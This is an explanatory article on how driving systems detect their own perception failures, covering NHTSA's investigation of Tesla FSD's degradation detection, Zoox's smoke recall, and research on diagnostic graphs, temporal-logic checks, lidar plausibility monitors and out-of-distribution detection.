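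On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was involved in a fatal crash. The car was a 2021 Model Y and the victim was a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com. Tesla reported the crash on 27 June 2024, under an NHTSA order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. The timing suggests that the crash prompted the update, but NHTSA has not established that it did.

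NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. It covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles and began with four crashes, the fatal one and three involving Model 3s. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the alleged problem as a failure "to react appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". By the time the agency closed the evaluation in March 2026, it had narrowed the alleged problem to the degradation detection system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver. The investigation was at first about how the car drove in poor visibility, but it had become mainly about self-diagnosis.

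By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. From Tesla's answers, NHTSA also learned of more crashes in similar surroundings where warnings were missing or late. In each of those, NHTSA said, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

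Tesla concluded that its update "may have affected" three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it at the time. The effect could have been an earlier warning that still came too late, so Tesla's conclusion doesn't mean the update would have prevented three crashes. Tesla apparently did not find that the update might have affected the other six.

The nine crashes don't measure how often the system works, because crash reports leave out the warnings that came in time. Estimating the miss rate would require knowing how often FSD encounters serious glare, fog or dust and how often it fails to detect them. The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA about limitations in how it stores and labels data that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

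On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The increase of almost 800,000 reflects the inclusion of more FSD-equipped cars, including newer model years, not the number of crashes. NHTSA's second summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), extended the agency's concern to the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that might be related. NHTSA must carry out an engineering analysis before it can proceed to a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), but it can close a case at this stage without a recall.

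### Tesla's response

Much of Tesla's detailed response is secret. Tesla asked for confidentiality for marked parts of its first answers in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024). NHTSA recorded in its *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) that a later response has no public version. Outsiders therefore know Tesla's analysis of the nine crashes mainly through NHTSA's summaries.

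Tesla publicly maintains that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates camera degradation in glare. The name suggests that the software works more directly from the sensor's light measurements than it would with an ordinary processed image. This could help when processing has discarded detail, but no software can recover a difference in brightness that a saturated pixel never recorded. It also wouldn't remove fog or dust. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the photon-counting update or which vehicles had it.

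Tesla's broader defence is that cars using FSD crash less often. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports company figures of about 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with features such as automatic emergency braking switched on. If the comparison is fair, FSD with a supervising driver has less than half the rate of major collisions.

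Even then, the average crash rate would reveal little about how FSD performs in glare or fog. Suppose FSD drives 1% of its miles in seriously reduced visibility and crashes ten times as often there as elsewhere. Its overall crash rate would be only 9% higher than if visibility made no difference. A large safety advantage on ordinary days could easily hide a poor warning system. Drivers may also switch FSD off in bad weather, which would lower its crash rate without improving its degradation detection.

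### The July 2026 questions and the softened alert

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests. Several concern timing, which determines whether a warning is useful. For each type of reduced visibility, the agency asks how long the system takes to recognise the condition after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after an alert it disengages. For each crash, Tesla must give the time between the last visibility alert and the impact. It must also describe any conditions the system cannot recognise.

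Other requests would let NHTSA judge the detector itself. Tesla must provide the classification cutoffs and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false alarms and the unnecessary braking they cause, and whether those changes led to more misses, a trade-off that a count of correct alarms alone could hide.

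In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" driver alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA wants to know why, which measurements Tesla used, and whether it studied how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise and respond when they need to intervene.

The change may have been reasonable if the red alert and chime appeared so often when FSD was coping well that drivers learned to ignore them. A quieter alert could then have kept the louder one for emergencies. But a driver looking at a mirror or out of the side window can hear a chime and may not notice a yellow message. In the 200-metre example, a driver who notices the message a second late loses 30 metres, nearly half the braking distance. Only Tesla's tests, if it did any, could show whether fewer ignored alerts made up for that loss.

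NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency believes the document is relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only design. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar catches situations that cameras miss, but the site is guessing from the title and admits it doesn't know what the document contains.

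Another request concerns whether each of 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk implies more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes these statements has less reason to act on a yellow alert in fog.

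Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and false alarms. The answer about the softened alert was still due in August. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published in October, lists no steps in the case after the March upgrade. NHTSA has raised concerns about Tesla's system but has not concluded that it has a defect.

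### Zoox's recall over heavy smoke

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, did conclude that its software had a defect. Its vehicles have no driver to warn, but they carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, so their monitors can compare more kinds of sensor data than Tesla's can.

On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox vehicle came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which contains the company's account, firefighters had not yet coned off the scene. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote Zoox employee, and the firefighters put out cones that blocked two of the three lanes. Zoox found no injuries and no similar event in its records.

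Zoox recalled the software on all 105 affected vehicles because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at emergency scenes. In poor visibility there, a vehicle could crash or get in the way of firefighters. Zoox filed the first version of its report with NHTSA on 8 July and released new software on 15 July. In the meantime, it strengthened its existing measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires.

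The filing describes the new software as an enhancement of an "existing capability" to detect smoke, so the vehicle could already recognise smoke to some extent when it entered the scene. Zoox left the field for the cause blank. The monitor may have missed the smoke, recognised it too late, or recognised it in time without making the vehicle stop. Each possibility would need a different repair, and only the first would clearly be a detection failure.

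NHTSA regards robotaxis driving into emergency scenes as a wider problem. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to autonomous vehicle companies that the agency had documented multiple cases. These cases may not all have involved smoke.

It will be hard to tell from Zoox's driving record whether the repair works. A fleet of 105 vehicles that had one such event in about two months could go a long time without another, even with the old software. The measures that keep the vehicles away from fires also make another less likely. Tests with real or simulated smoke would be more informative, particularly if Zoox published how far from the smoke its vehicles stopped.

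## Contradictions between parts of the perception system

A monitor can check an image for signs of glare and fog. But a neural network can also fail to detect a pedestrian in a clear, well-exposed image, and checking the image won't reveal that error. Comparing outputs that should agree can expose such errors, as well as degraded cameras. If the lidar detects an obstacle 40 metres ahead and the camera detects none, the monitor can detect that something is wrong without determining what is actually on the road.

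The outputs can come from different sensors, as here, from the same sensor at different times, or from different stages of the software. In the last case, for example, an obstacle that both the camera and the lidar report should still be on the list after the software merges their results.

### From failed tests to the wrong output

A failed comparison doesn't reveal which side is wrong, just as with two pressure sensors that disagree. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) combines many comparisons in a "diagnostic graph".

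Engineers start the graph by listing the perception modules, such as the camera detector and the lidar detector, and the output of each. They then list the ways each output can go wrong, known as failure modes. A detector may miss an obstacle, misplace it or mislabel it. Next, the engineers add consistency tests and link each one to the failure modes it could reveal. For instance, a test that compares the camera's obstacles with the lidar's is linked to failure modes of both detectors. Finally, they add what they already know about the system, such as that a wrong output implies a problem in the module that produced it.

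While the vehicle drives, it runs all the tests, and an algorithm looks for the failures that best explain the results. One approach is to choose the smallest possible set. Each failure mode gets a value fᵢ, which is 1 if the failure is present and 0 if it isn't, and the algorithm solves this problem:

Minimise f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ, so that every failed test has a link to at least one failure with fᵢ = 1

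This is a reasonable approach as long as few things go wrong at once.

Antonante and colleagues distinguish detection (establishing that something is wrong) from identification (establishing what is wrong). Detection is easier and may be enough to justify slowing down. Identification lets the vehicle ignore the wrong output and keep using the others. It also helps the vehicle judge how urgent the problem is, because misjudging the position of a car on the far side of a divided highway is less dangerous than overlooking a pedestrian.

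### One detector wrong, then two

Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the road 40 metres ahead of a car, within range of its camera, lidar and radar. The monitor compares the three sensors' obstacle lists in pairs, and a test fails if one list contains an obstacle that the other lacks.

If only the camera detector misses the pedestrian, both tests that involve the camera fail, and the test between lidar and radar passes. A single error in the camera's output would explain these results. The alternative explanation, that lidar and radar both report the same nonexistent pedestrian, would require two errors. The algorithm therefore correctly attributes the error to the camera detector.

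Now suppose the camera and lidar detectors both miss the pedestrian. Their lists agree, so the test comparing them passes, but both tests that involve the radar fail. The explanation that requires the fewest errors is now that the radar alone is wrong and has reported an obstacle that doesn't exist. The monitor has correctly detected a problem but identified the wrong cause, and a car that acted on this diagnosis would discard its only correct output.

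| What happens | Camera–lidar test | Camera–radar test | Lidar–radar test | Smallest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera overlooks the pedestrian | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera is wrong (correct) |
| Camera and lidar overlook the pedestrian | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar is wrong (incorrect) |
| Radar reports a ghost | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar is wrong (correct) |
| All three overlook the pedestrian | Pass | Pass | Pass | Nothing is wrong (incorrect) |

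A radar ghost produces exactly the same test results as a pedestrian whom the camera and lidar both miss, so no algorithm can tell the two apart from these tests alone. The car could slow down in either case, but it would then brake unnecessarily for ghosts.

Knowing how often each error occurs can help the algorithm choose the most likely combination of failures instead of the smallest. Antonante and colleagues also describe a probabilistic version that does this, in which each test has some chance of catching each failure and some chance of a false alarm. Their basic formula calculates the chance that a test passes by multiplying the chances that each failure mode, present or absent, doesn't trigger it. Suppose the test between camera and lidar has a 90% chance of catching an error in either list and a 2% chance of a false alarm from each correct list. If only the camera is wrong, the test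 passes with a probability of 0.1 × 0.98, or about 10%. If both are wrong, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

That second number is far too low for the pedestrian in the example. The formula counts the lidar's error as another chance for the test to fail, but when both detectors miss the same person, their outputs agree and the test passes. The formula works better for unrelated errors, such as the camera missing a pedestrian while the lidar misplaces a van.

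### Why t wrong units require 2t + 1

In 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien studied a similar problem in computing, asking how a group of processors could find its faulty members by testing each other. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) describes this model and extends it to perception.

In the model, all the processors perform the same computation, and each compares its result with those of certain others. A healthy processor's test results are always correct, but a faulty one may pass or fail any processor it tests, so two faulty processors can pass each other. Something outside the group collects the test results and decides which processors are faulty. A system needs at least 2t + 1 processors to guarantee that up to t faulty ones can be identified.

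Four processors that test one another cannot always identify two faulty ones. Suppose A and B are healthy, so they pass each other and fail C and D, while the faulty C and D happen to pass each other and fail A and B. The results could be exactly the same if C and D were the healthy pair, so nobody can tell which pair to trust. With a fifth processor and at most two faults, the healthy ones are always in the majority.

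To identify up to t faulty processors, a group needs enough processors, and at least t others must test each one, with the tests suitably spread across the group. Suppose five processors form a ring and each tests only the next. Five would be enough to identify two faults with suitable tests, but here each processor has only one tester, so the ring is guaranteed to identify only one. If processor 5 reports that processor 1 is faulty, for example, 1 may be the only faulty one. But 2 may be faulty too, because only 1 tests it and a faulty processor's results are unreliable.

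The rule explains the pedestrian example. With three detectors, the system can identify one that is wrong, but identifying two would take at least five. A carmaker could add cameras to reach five, but the guarantee applies only while no more than two detectors are wrong, and a low sun can blind every forward-facing camera at once.

Perception also differs from the 1967 model in several ways. The modules don't all perform the same computation. A satellite receiver estimates where the car is, while software that compares successive camera images estimates how far it has moved. The two also produce results at different rates. The tests can therefore compare only what the outputs have in common and must allow for the time between them. A comparison can also give the wrong result when one of the detectors is healthy, for instance if the software matches the wrong pair of obstacles.

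### Experiments on Baidu's Apollo software

Antonante and colleagues tested diagnostic graphs on version 7 of Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL driving simulator. They monitored four modules: the camera, lidar and radar detectors, and the fusion software that merges their results. Separate tests compared the number, positions and labels of obstacles for each of the six possible pairs of outputs, making 18 tests in total.

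The first test counted the obstacles that each module reported in an area both could observe, and failed if the counts differed. It would pass if the camera missed a pedestrian but reported a nonexistent one elsewhere in that area. The position test would probably still fail, because it required the two modules' positions for each obstacle to be less than 2.5 metres apart.

The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck blocking the lane, a cyclist crossing a junction and two turkeys walking onto the road. The researchers varied the time of day and the weather. They ran the tests every 0.3 seconds, collected 1,650 snapshots and kept 165 for the final evaluation. The simulator supplied the true positions of the obstacles, so the researchers knew which outputs were wrong.

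They compared the smallest-set and probabilistic algorithms with several neural networks trained on examples to diagnose failures. They also tried two simple rules. One treated every output involved in a failed test as wrong. The other ranked the modules by reliability in advance, with radar first and camera last, and attributed each failed test to the lower-ranked module.

| Method | Identification accuracy | Detection accuracy | Average running time |
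|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 93.3% | 76.7% | 0.8 ms |
| Most accurate neural network at identification | 92.8% | 76.7% | 0.6 ms |
| Reliability ranking | 92.4% | 89.1% | 0.1 ms |
| Smallest set | 91.1% | 89.1% | 3.3 ms |
| Every output involved | 84.9% | 89.1% | 0.1 ms |

The probabilistic algorithm identified failures most accurately, but it beat the reliability ranking by less than one percentage point. With 16 failure modes in each of 165 snapshots, the difference is about 24 of 2,640 judgements. The accuracy figures are also inflated because most failure modes are absent at any given moment. If 10 of 100 possible failures were present, a monitor that never reported any would be 90% accurate. The probabilistic algorithm identified only about 67% of the failures that occurred, and about 85% of the failures it reported were real.

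The simple rules were better at detection because they raised an alarm whenever any test failed, while the probabilistic algorithm sometimes treated a failed test as a false alarm. The gap was mostly in judging whether the modules had failed. On the outputs alone, which matter more to a moving car, the probabilistic algorithm reached 88.5%, almost the same as the simple rules. A developer could therefore use a simple rule to decide when to slow down and a more complex algorithm to work out what went wrong.

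All the methods in the table ran fast enough to use while driving. Combining two consecutive snapshots raised the probabilistic algorithm's accuracy slightly, to 93.6% for identification and 81.6% for detection, and the algorithm still took only a few milliseconds.

The researchers also calculated how many simultaneous failures their 18 tests were guaranteed to identify. The number was five if every test failed whenever something it covered was wrong. It fell to three if a test could pass when everything it covered was wrong, as when two detectors overlook the same pedestrian. If a test could pass whenever anything it covered was wrong, there was no guarantee. The smallest-set algorithm in the experiments used this last assumption, so its results had no guarantee.

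In another scenario, which the algorithm had not encountered in training, a deer crossed in front of the car. The radar detected the deer and the camera didn't, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second, or 19 mph, and could have stopped in 1.4 seconds. It hit the deer because the experiment tested only the diagnosis and nothing in the car responded to the alarm.

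The alarm stopped as the car got closer, however. The deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's, but for a few metres neither the camera nor the lidar detected it. The tests therefore passed, and the monitor reported no failure until the radar detected the deer again. A car that resumed its speed when the alarm stopped would have accelerated towards the deer. The researchers suggest that a better test would allow for an obstacle probably still being there after it leaves the field of view.

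The researchers repeated the scenario ten times in different light and weather. On average, the alarm came 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms. Ten runs are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and they left tests on real driving data for later.

### Rules about how objects behave over time

A car with only one kind of sensor can still check whether its detections make sense from one image to the next. *PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for this. Engineers write rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events, and the software checks the detections in each new image against those rules.

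One rule checks for objects that appear from nowhere. If the detector is more than 80% confident about an object that isn't close to the edge of the image, it must also have detected that object in the previous image with more than 70% confidence. The edge condition avoids false alarms for cars that have just driven into view. But a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also appears in the middle of the image, so the rule can raise an alarm about a correct detection.

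A second rule requires the box around an object to overlap its box in the previous image by at least 30%. If a box is 40 pixels wide and keeps its size, it can move sideways by up to 28 pixels without breaking the rule. A larger jump suggests that the software has confused two objects. But a distant car's box is so small that a pothole might shake the camera enough to break the rule.

Antonante and colleagues quote another rule of this kind. If the software labels an object as a cyclist with a probability above 70%, it must still label the object as a cyclist, with a probability above 60%, in each of the next five images. A similar rule might have raised an alarm in Tempe, where the Uber car's software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg.

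Balakrishnan and colleagues tested PerceMon in the CARLA driving simulator, with scenarios such as a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset. Checking a rule took about 7 microseconds with two objects in view and about half a millisecond with ten. They didn't report how many detection errors the rules caught or how many false alarms they raised, so the experiment shows only that a car could run the checks in time. An object that the detector never finds doesn't break any of these rules.

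### Checks against raw lidar data

If the error is in a neural network, a simpler program can compare the network's list of objects with the sensor measurements. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor of this kind built at Intel Labs. The monitor divides the area around the car into a grid, typically with cells half a metre wide, and uses the lidar's reflections to estimate the probability that each cell contains an obstacle. It leaves out reflections from the road surface and from things the car can drive under.

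The monitor then lays the reported objects over the grid. An occupied cell that no object covers suggests the perception software missed something, and an object that covers no occupied cells may not exist. If the software reports a car in the wrong place, some of the cells the real car occupies fall outside the reported car's outline.

Cell size limits how small an error the monitor can find. A small displacement may leave every reflection in the same cell, and in the worst case the object moves along the cell's diagonal. With 0.5-metre cells and a 0.1-metre safety margin, the smallest displacement the monitor is guaranteed to find is √2 × (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.85 metres, plus an allowance for uncertainty in the object's measured edges.

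Buerkle and colleagues added a second check, based on movement. It uses an object's speed and direction to predict its position a moment later, then compares the prediction with the next reported position. It also rejects impossible movements, such as a car accelerating at more than 7 m/s².

To test both checks, the researchers took correct lists of objects from CARLA and added errors. They considered position errors of about 1 metre and speed errors of about 3 metres per second typical of potentially dangerous errors. With half-metre cells, the lidar check reliably found constant position errors of 0.7 metres or more. The movement check couldn't find these at all, because an object that is always a metre out of place still moves normally. But it was good at finding brief errors, and in one test it caught more than 95% of sudden position jumps larger than 0.4 metres.

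Constant errors in speed were harder to detect. The lidar check uses only positions, and the movement check was reliable only for errors above 6 metres per second, twice the size the researchers considered dangerous. If the software keeps reporting that a car ahead is travelling at 15 metres per second when it is travelling at 11, the monitor may not detect the error, and the vehicle may follow too closely.

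The researchers also ran the lidar check on real recordings from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, again with artificial position errors. It found about 90% of the larger errors. Most of the larger ones it missed involved objects hidden from the lidar. Each check took less than 20 milliseconds on a low-power processor that could meet automotive safety requirements.

The false-alarm rate of the movement check stayed below 0.5%, which the researchers call negligible. If that rate applies to each check of each object, a car that checks 30 objects ten times a second could still have more than one false alarm every second.

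### Recent work and a test on a real car

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the few recent tests on a real vehicle, a Volkswagen ID.3 fitted with a camera-based and a lidar-based detector. In a German parking lot, the team put a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera software classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar software didn't recognise any vehicle. When the box entered the area the car would need for braking, the monitor detected the contradiction and triggered an emergency stop.

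Comparing only objects inside this area should reduce false alarms, because two detectors often disagree about distant objects that don't matter yet. The full design calls for a majority of independent detectors to confirm each object, but two detectors that disagree can't form a majority. By the 2t + 1 rule, two units can detect a contradiction but can't be guaranteed to identify even one wrong unit. The car stopped without resolving the contradiction, which was sensible because a box really was in the way. The researchers describe their evaluation as qualitative and report no error rates, so we can't tell from the test how often the car would stop for no reason in traffic.

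Engineers can also settle a contradiction by deciding in advance which detector takes priority. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), when the neural networks miss a critical obstacle, a simple geometric lidar detector overrides them and applies the brakes. Engineers can calculate which obstacles this detector is certain to find, and use that to work out the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. The guarantee assumes that every sensor works correctly, so it wouldn't hold if mud covered the lidar.

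A perception system can also check its detections against raw radar data. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes a method that uses a detected vehicle's position, size and direction to calculate the radar reflections it should produce, then measures how much these differ from the real ones.

Some newer driving systems have fewer separate modules to compare because a single model processes the view of the road, generates its reasoning as text and plans a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a monitor that uses a language model to check whether the reasoning matches the path. If the reasoning is that the car will keep its distance, but the path takes it closer to the vehicle ahead, the monitor should raise an alarm. Measured against human judgements, the best version scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines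 false alarms and misses.

That version received the path relative to the lane instead of as raw coordinates, which prevented many false alarms on bends. In one example, the text described a small move to the left, and the car did move left within its lane, but the lane curved to the right, so the car ended up 6.58 metres to the right of its original heading. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, however, its reasoning and its path can match and the car can still hit her.

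### When every output agrees

Detectors can agree and still be wrong, so their agreement is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) compares how well three camera detectors and three lidar detectors detected pedestrians. Distance affected the camera detectors more, while the pedestrian's movement affected the lidar detectors more. These differences make comparison useful, since lidar may find a distant pedestrian whom the camera misses. But all six detectors did worse when less of the pedestrian was visible. Someone half hidden behind a parked car, who may be about to step into the road, is therefore harder for both kinds of sensor to detect.

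Antonante and colleagues point out that similar training data can have the same effect. Two networks that have learned from the same kinds of pictures may give the same wrong label to an unusual vehicle. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also warns that backup sensors may not help when software freezes or delays their data on the way to fusion. If a shared computer delayed the camera and lidar data by half a second, the two could agree on the position of a car that, at highway speed, had since moved 15 metres.

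If every detector overlooks a pedestrian, further comparisons of their outputs won't reveal the error, because the outputs agree. The monitor needs another sign of the error, which may be available inside the neural network. The monitor in *TRIM* (2026), for example, tracks the internal signals of a single lidar detector over several frames. On nuScenes data, it was better at recognising when the detector had overlooked an object than a similar monitor that used only one frame.

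## Unfamiliar scenes and the confidence of neural networks

While *TRIM* checks for overlooked objects, other monitors estimate how closely the current scene resembles a neural network's training data, or how confident the network is in its output. They don't need a second sensor or a list of known dangers, so they might react to something no engineer thought of, such as a mattress on a highway. Their usefulness depends on how often unfamiliar scenes or low confidence coincide with danger.

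### Unfamiliar, uncertain and wrong

An anomaly is an input unlike those that developers used to train or test the system. An output is uncertain if the network gives similar probabilities to several answers, and it is wrong if it doesn't match what is on the road. Anomalies, uncertainty and errors can each occur without the others.

A lorry decorated as a dragon for a carnival is unfamiliar, but the network may still correctly label it as a vehicle with a probability of 98%, and the car can follow it like any other lorry. A small delivery van is a common sight, but the network may give it a 52% chance of being a van and a 48% chance of being a car. That output is correct but uncertain, and the uncertainty hardly matters because the car would brake for either. The network can also be confident and wrong in a familiar scene. If a pedestrian in dark clothing stands at a crossing much like thousands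 in the training data, and the network labels that part of the image as road with a probability of 99%, the car may hit her.

For this reason, *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs. It warns that very good results at recognising unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adds that even the training data often contain examples that the network gets wrong, and a monitor that flags only unfamiliar inputs would accept those.

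### Two ways to measure a monitor

Like the fog classifier described earlier, most of these monitors produce a score and need a threshold above which they flag a case. To compare scores before choosing a threshold, researchers often plot the share of dangerous cases caught against the share of harmless cases flagged, for every possible threshold. This plot is called the ROC curve. The area under it, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score that separates the two groups perfectly gives 1.

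The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, describes a single point on the curve. Researchers lower the threshold until the monitor catches 95% of the dangerous cases, then calculate the share of harmless ones it flags. In the fog example, the lower threshold caught 95 of 100 foggy images and wrongly flagged 300 of 10,000 clear ones, so the FPR95 was 3%.

*TRIM* had an AUROC of 0.704 and an FPR95 of 75.9%. In 918 of the 6,019 nuScenes lidar frames tested, the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead. Set to catch 95% of these errors, the monitor would flag about 870 of those frames, along with about 3,870 in which the detector had missed nothing. Set to catch only half of the errors, it would still flag 24% of the error-free frames.

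### The network's own probabilities

The cheapest score is the network's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

If the raw scores are 6 for car, 2 for pedestrian and 1 for road, the probabilities are 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. A simple monitor raises an alarm when the highest probability is low.

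The formula depends only on the differences between the raw scores. If a mattress matches all three classes poorly and gets scores of 1, −3 and −4, the differences are the same as before, so the network again gives "car" a probability of 97.6%. The probabilities must add up to 100%, and the network in this example has no "none of these" class.

Confidence is even less useful when the detector misses an object completely, because it assigns no probability to an object it hasn't detected. *TRIM* tested low confidence as a warning of missed objects and reported an AUROC of 0.436, worse than guessing. According to the paper, this is probably because busy scenes contain more objects to miss, but also more objects that the detector is very sure about.

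### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task from different random starting points. On a familiar car, five of them might all give "car" a probability between 96% and 98%. On the mattress, they might give 90%, 70%, 40%, 35% and 20%, because nothing in the training data made their outputs for mattresses match. The monitor uses the spread as its score. Running five networks takes roughly five times the computing power of one, unless they share some layers. A less demanding method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with different parts switched off at random.

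The evidence for ensembles is mixed. In simulated driving, *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) found that an ensemble detected most impending failures with no false alarms. But in a 2021 benchmark of strange objects in road images, described below, an ensemble did worse than the highest class probability from a single network. The tasks were different, since the first was to predict when a car would fail and the second was to find the pixels of an object. Shared training data can also make an ensemble's networks agree on a wrong answer, as it can with separate detectors.

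### Reconstruction error and SelfOracle

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then redraws the image from that list. If it has practised only on sunny roads, it redraws sunny roads well and a snowstorm badly. The difference between the original and the redrawn image, the reconstruction error, can therefore indicate an unfamiliar scene:

Reconstruction error = average of (original pixel value − redrawn pixel value)²

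Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used this idea in a monitor called SelfOracle. They recorded the errors during normal driving and fitted a gamma distribution to them, which let them choose a threshold for any false-alarm rate they were willing to accept. With the values they give for one set of images, the average error is about 0.038, and about 1% of normal images would exceed a threshold of 0.065. SelfOracle averages the error over several frames so that a single odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.

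The experiment consisted of 72 simulations, with three driving networks on three tracks in eight conditions. One condition matched those used in training, and the others added darkness, rain, snow, fog or a combination of these. The researchers divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. SelfOracle had to raise an alarm in a window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

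With a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, the best version caught 405 of 526 such windows, or 77%. It also raised 1,027 false alarms in the altered conditions, so only 28% of its alarms there came before a crash or a departure from the road. Its AUROC was still high, at 0.924. The paper's introduction reports the 77% alongside a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the rate in the results is 4.6%. A stricter threshold lowered that rate to 0.2% but also lowered detection to 56%.

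SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to the event. The researchers warn that this may be because the weather on their tracks worsened gradually, which gave early signs of trouble. Most of the conditions the monitor had to recognise were also forms of poor visibility, which degradation detection can look for directly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how SelfOracle would perform on a clear day with an unexpected object, such as a mattress, on the road.

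### Distance from the training data

Inside a network, each layer turns the image into a list of numbers called features. Images with similar content tend to have similar features, so a monitor can store the features of the training images and measure how far a new image is from them. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies. If the features vary independently, it is:

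D = √[((x₁ − μ₁) ÷ σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂) ÷ σ₂)² + …]

Here x is the new value of a feature, μ is its average in training and σ is its standard deviation, the typical distance from that average. Suppose one feature has an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. A new image has values of 14 and 60. The second value is further from its average, but only by half a standard deviation, while the first is four standard deviations away. The distance is √(16 + 0.25) ≈ 4.0, almost entirely because of the first feature.

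Another method measures the distance to the most similar training examples. *TRIM* described each lidar frame with 3,200 numbers and compared it with the 50 nearest frames in which the detector had missed nothing. This method's AUROC was 0.617, higher than that of the detector's confidence but lower than that of a monitor trained on examples of missed objects.

Distance methods react to any change that affects the features, including a harmless one. A road with unusual paving may be further from the training data than an ordinary road where the detector has missed a pedestrian.

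### The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced two sets of real images for comparing such methods. One has 100 images with 26 types of unfamiliar object, such as animals and odd vehicles, anywhere in the scene. The other has 327 images with 31 types of obstacle on the road, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. Each method gave every pixel an anomaly score, and the table lists the pixel-level FPR95.

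| Method | Unfamiliar objects | Obstacles on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 72.0% | 16.6% |
| Ensemble | 91.1% | 77.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.0% | 13.1% |
| Redrawing the image | 25.9% | 4.7% |
| Training with extra objects | 15.0% | 0.8% |

The most successful method in the table also trained the network on images of objects outside the normal classes, teaching it to spread its probability evenly across the classes instead of choosing one. This partly solves the mattress problem, but no training set can include every object that might fall onto the road.

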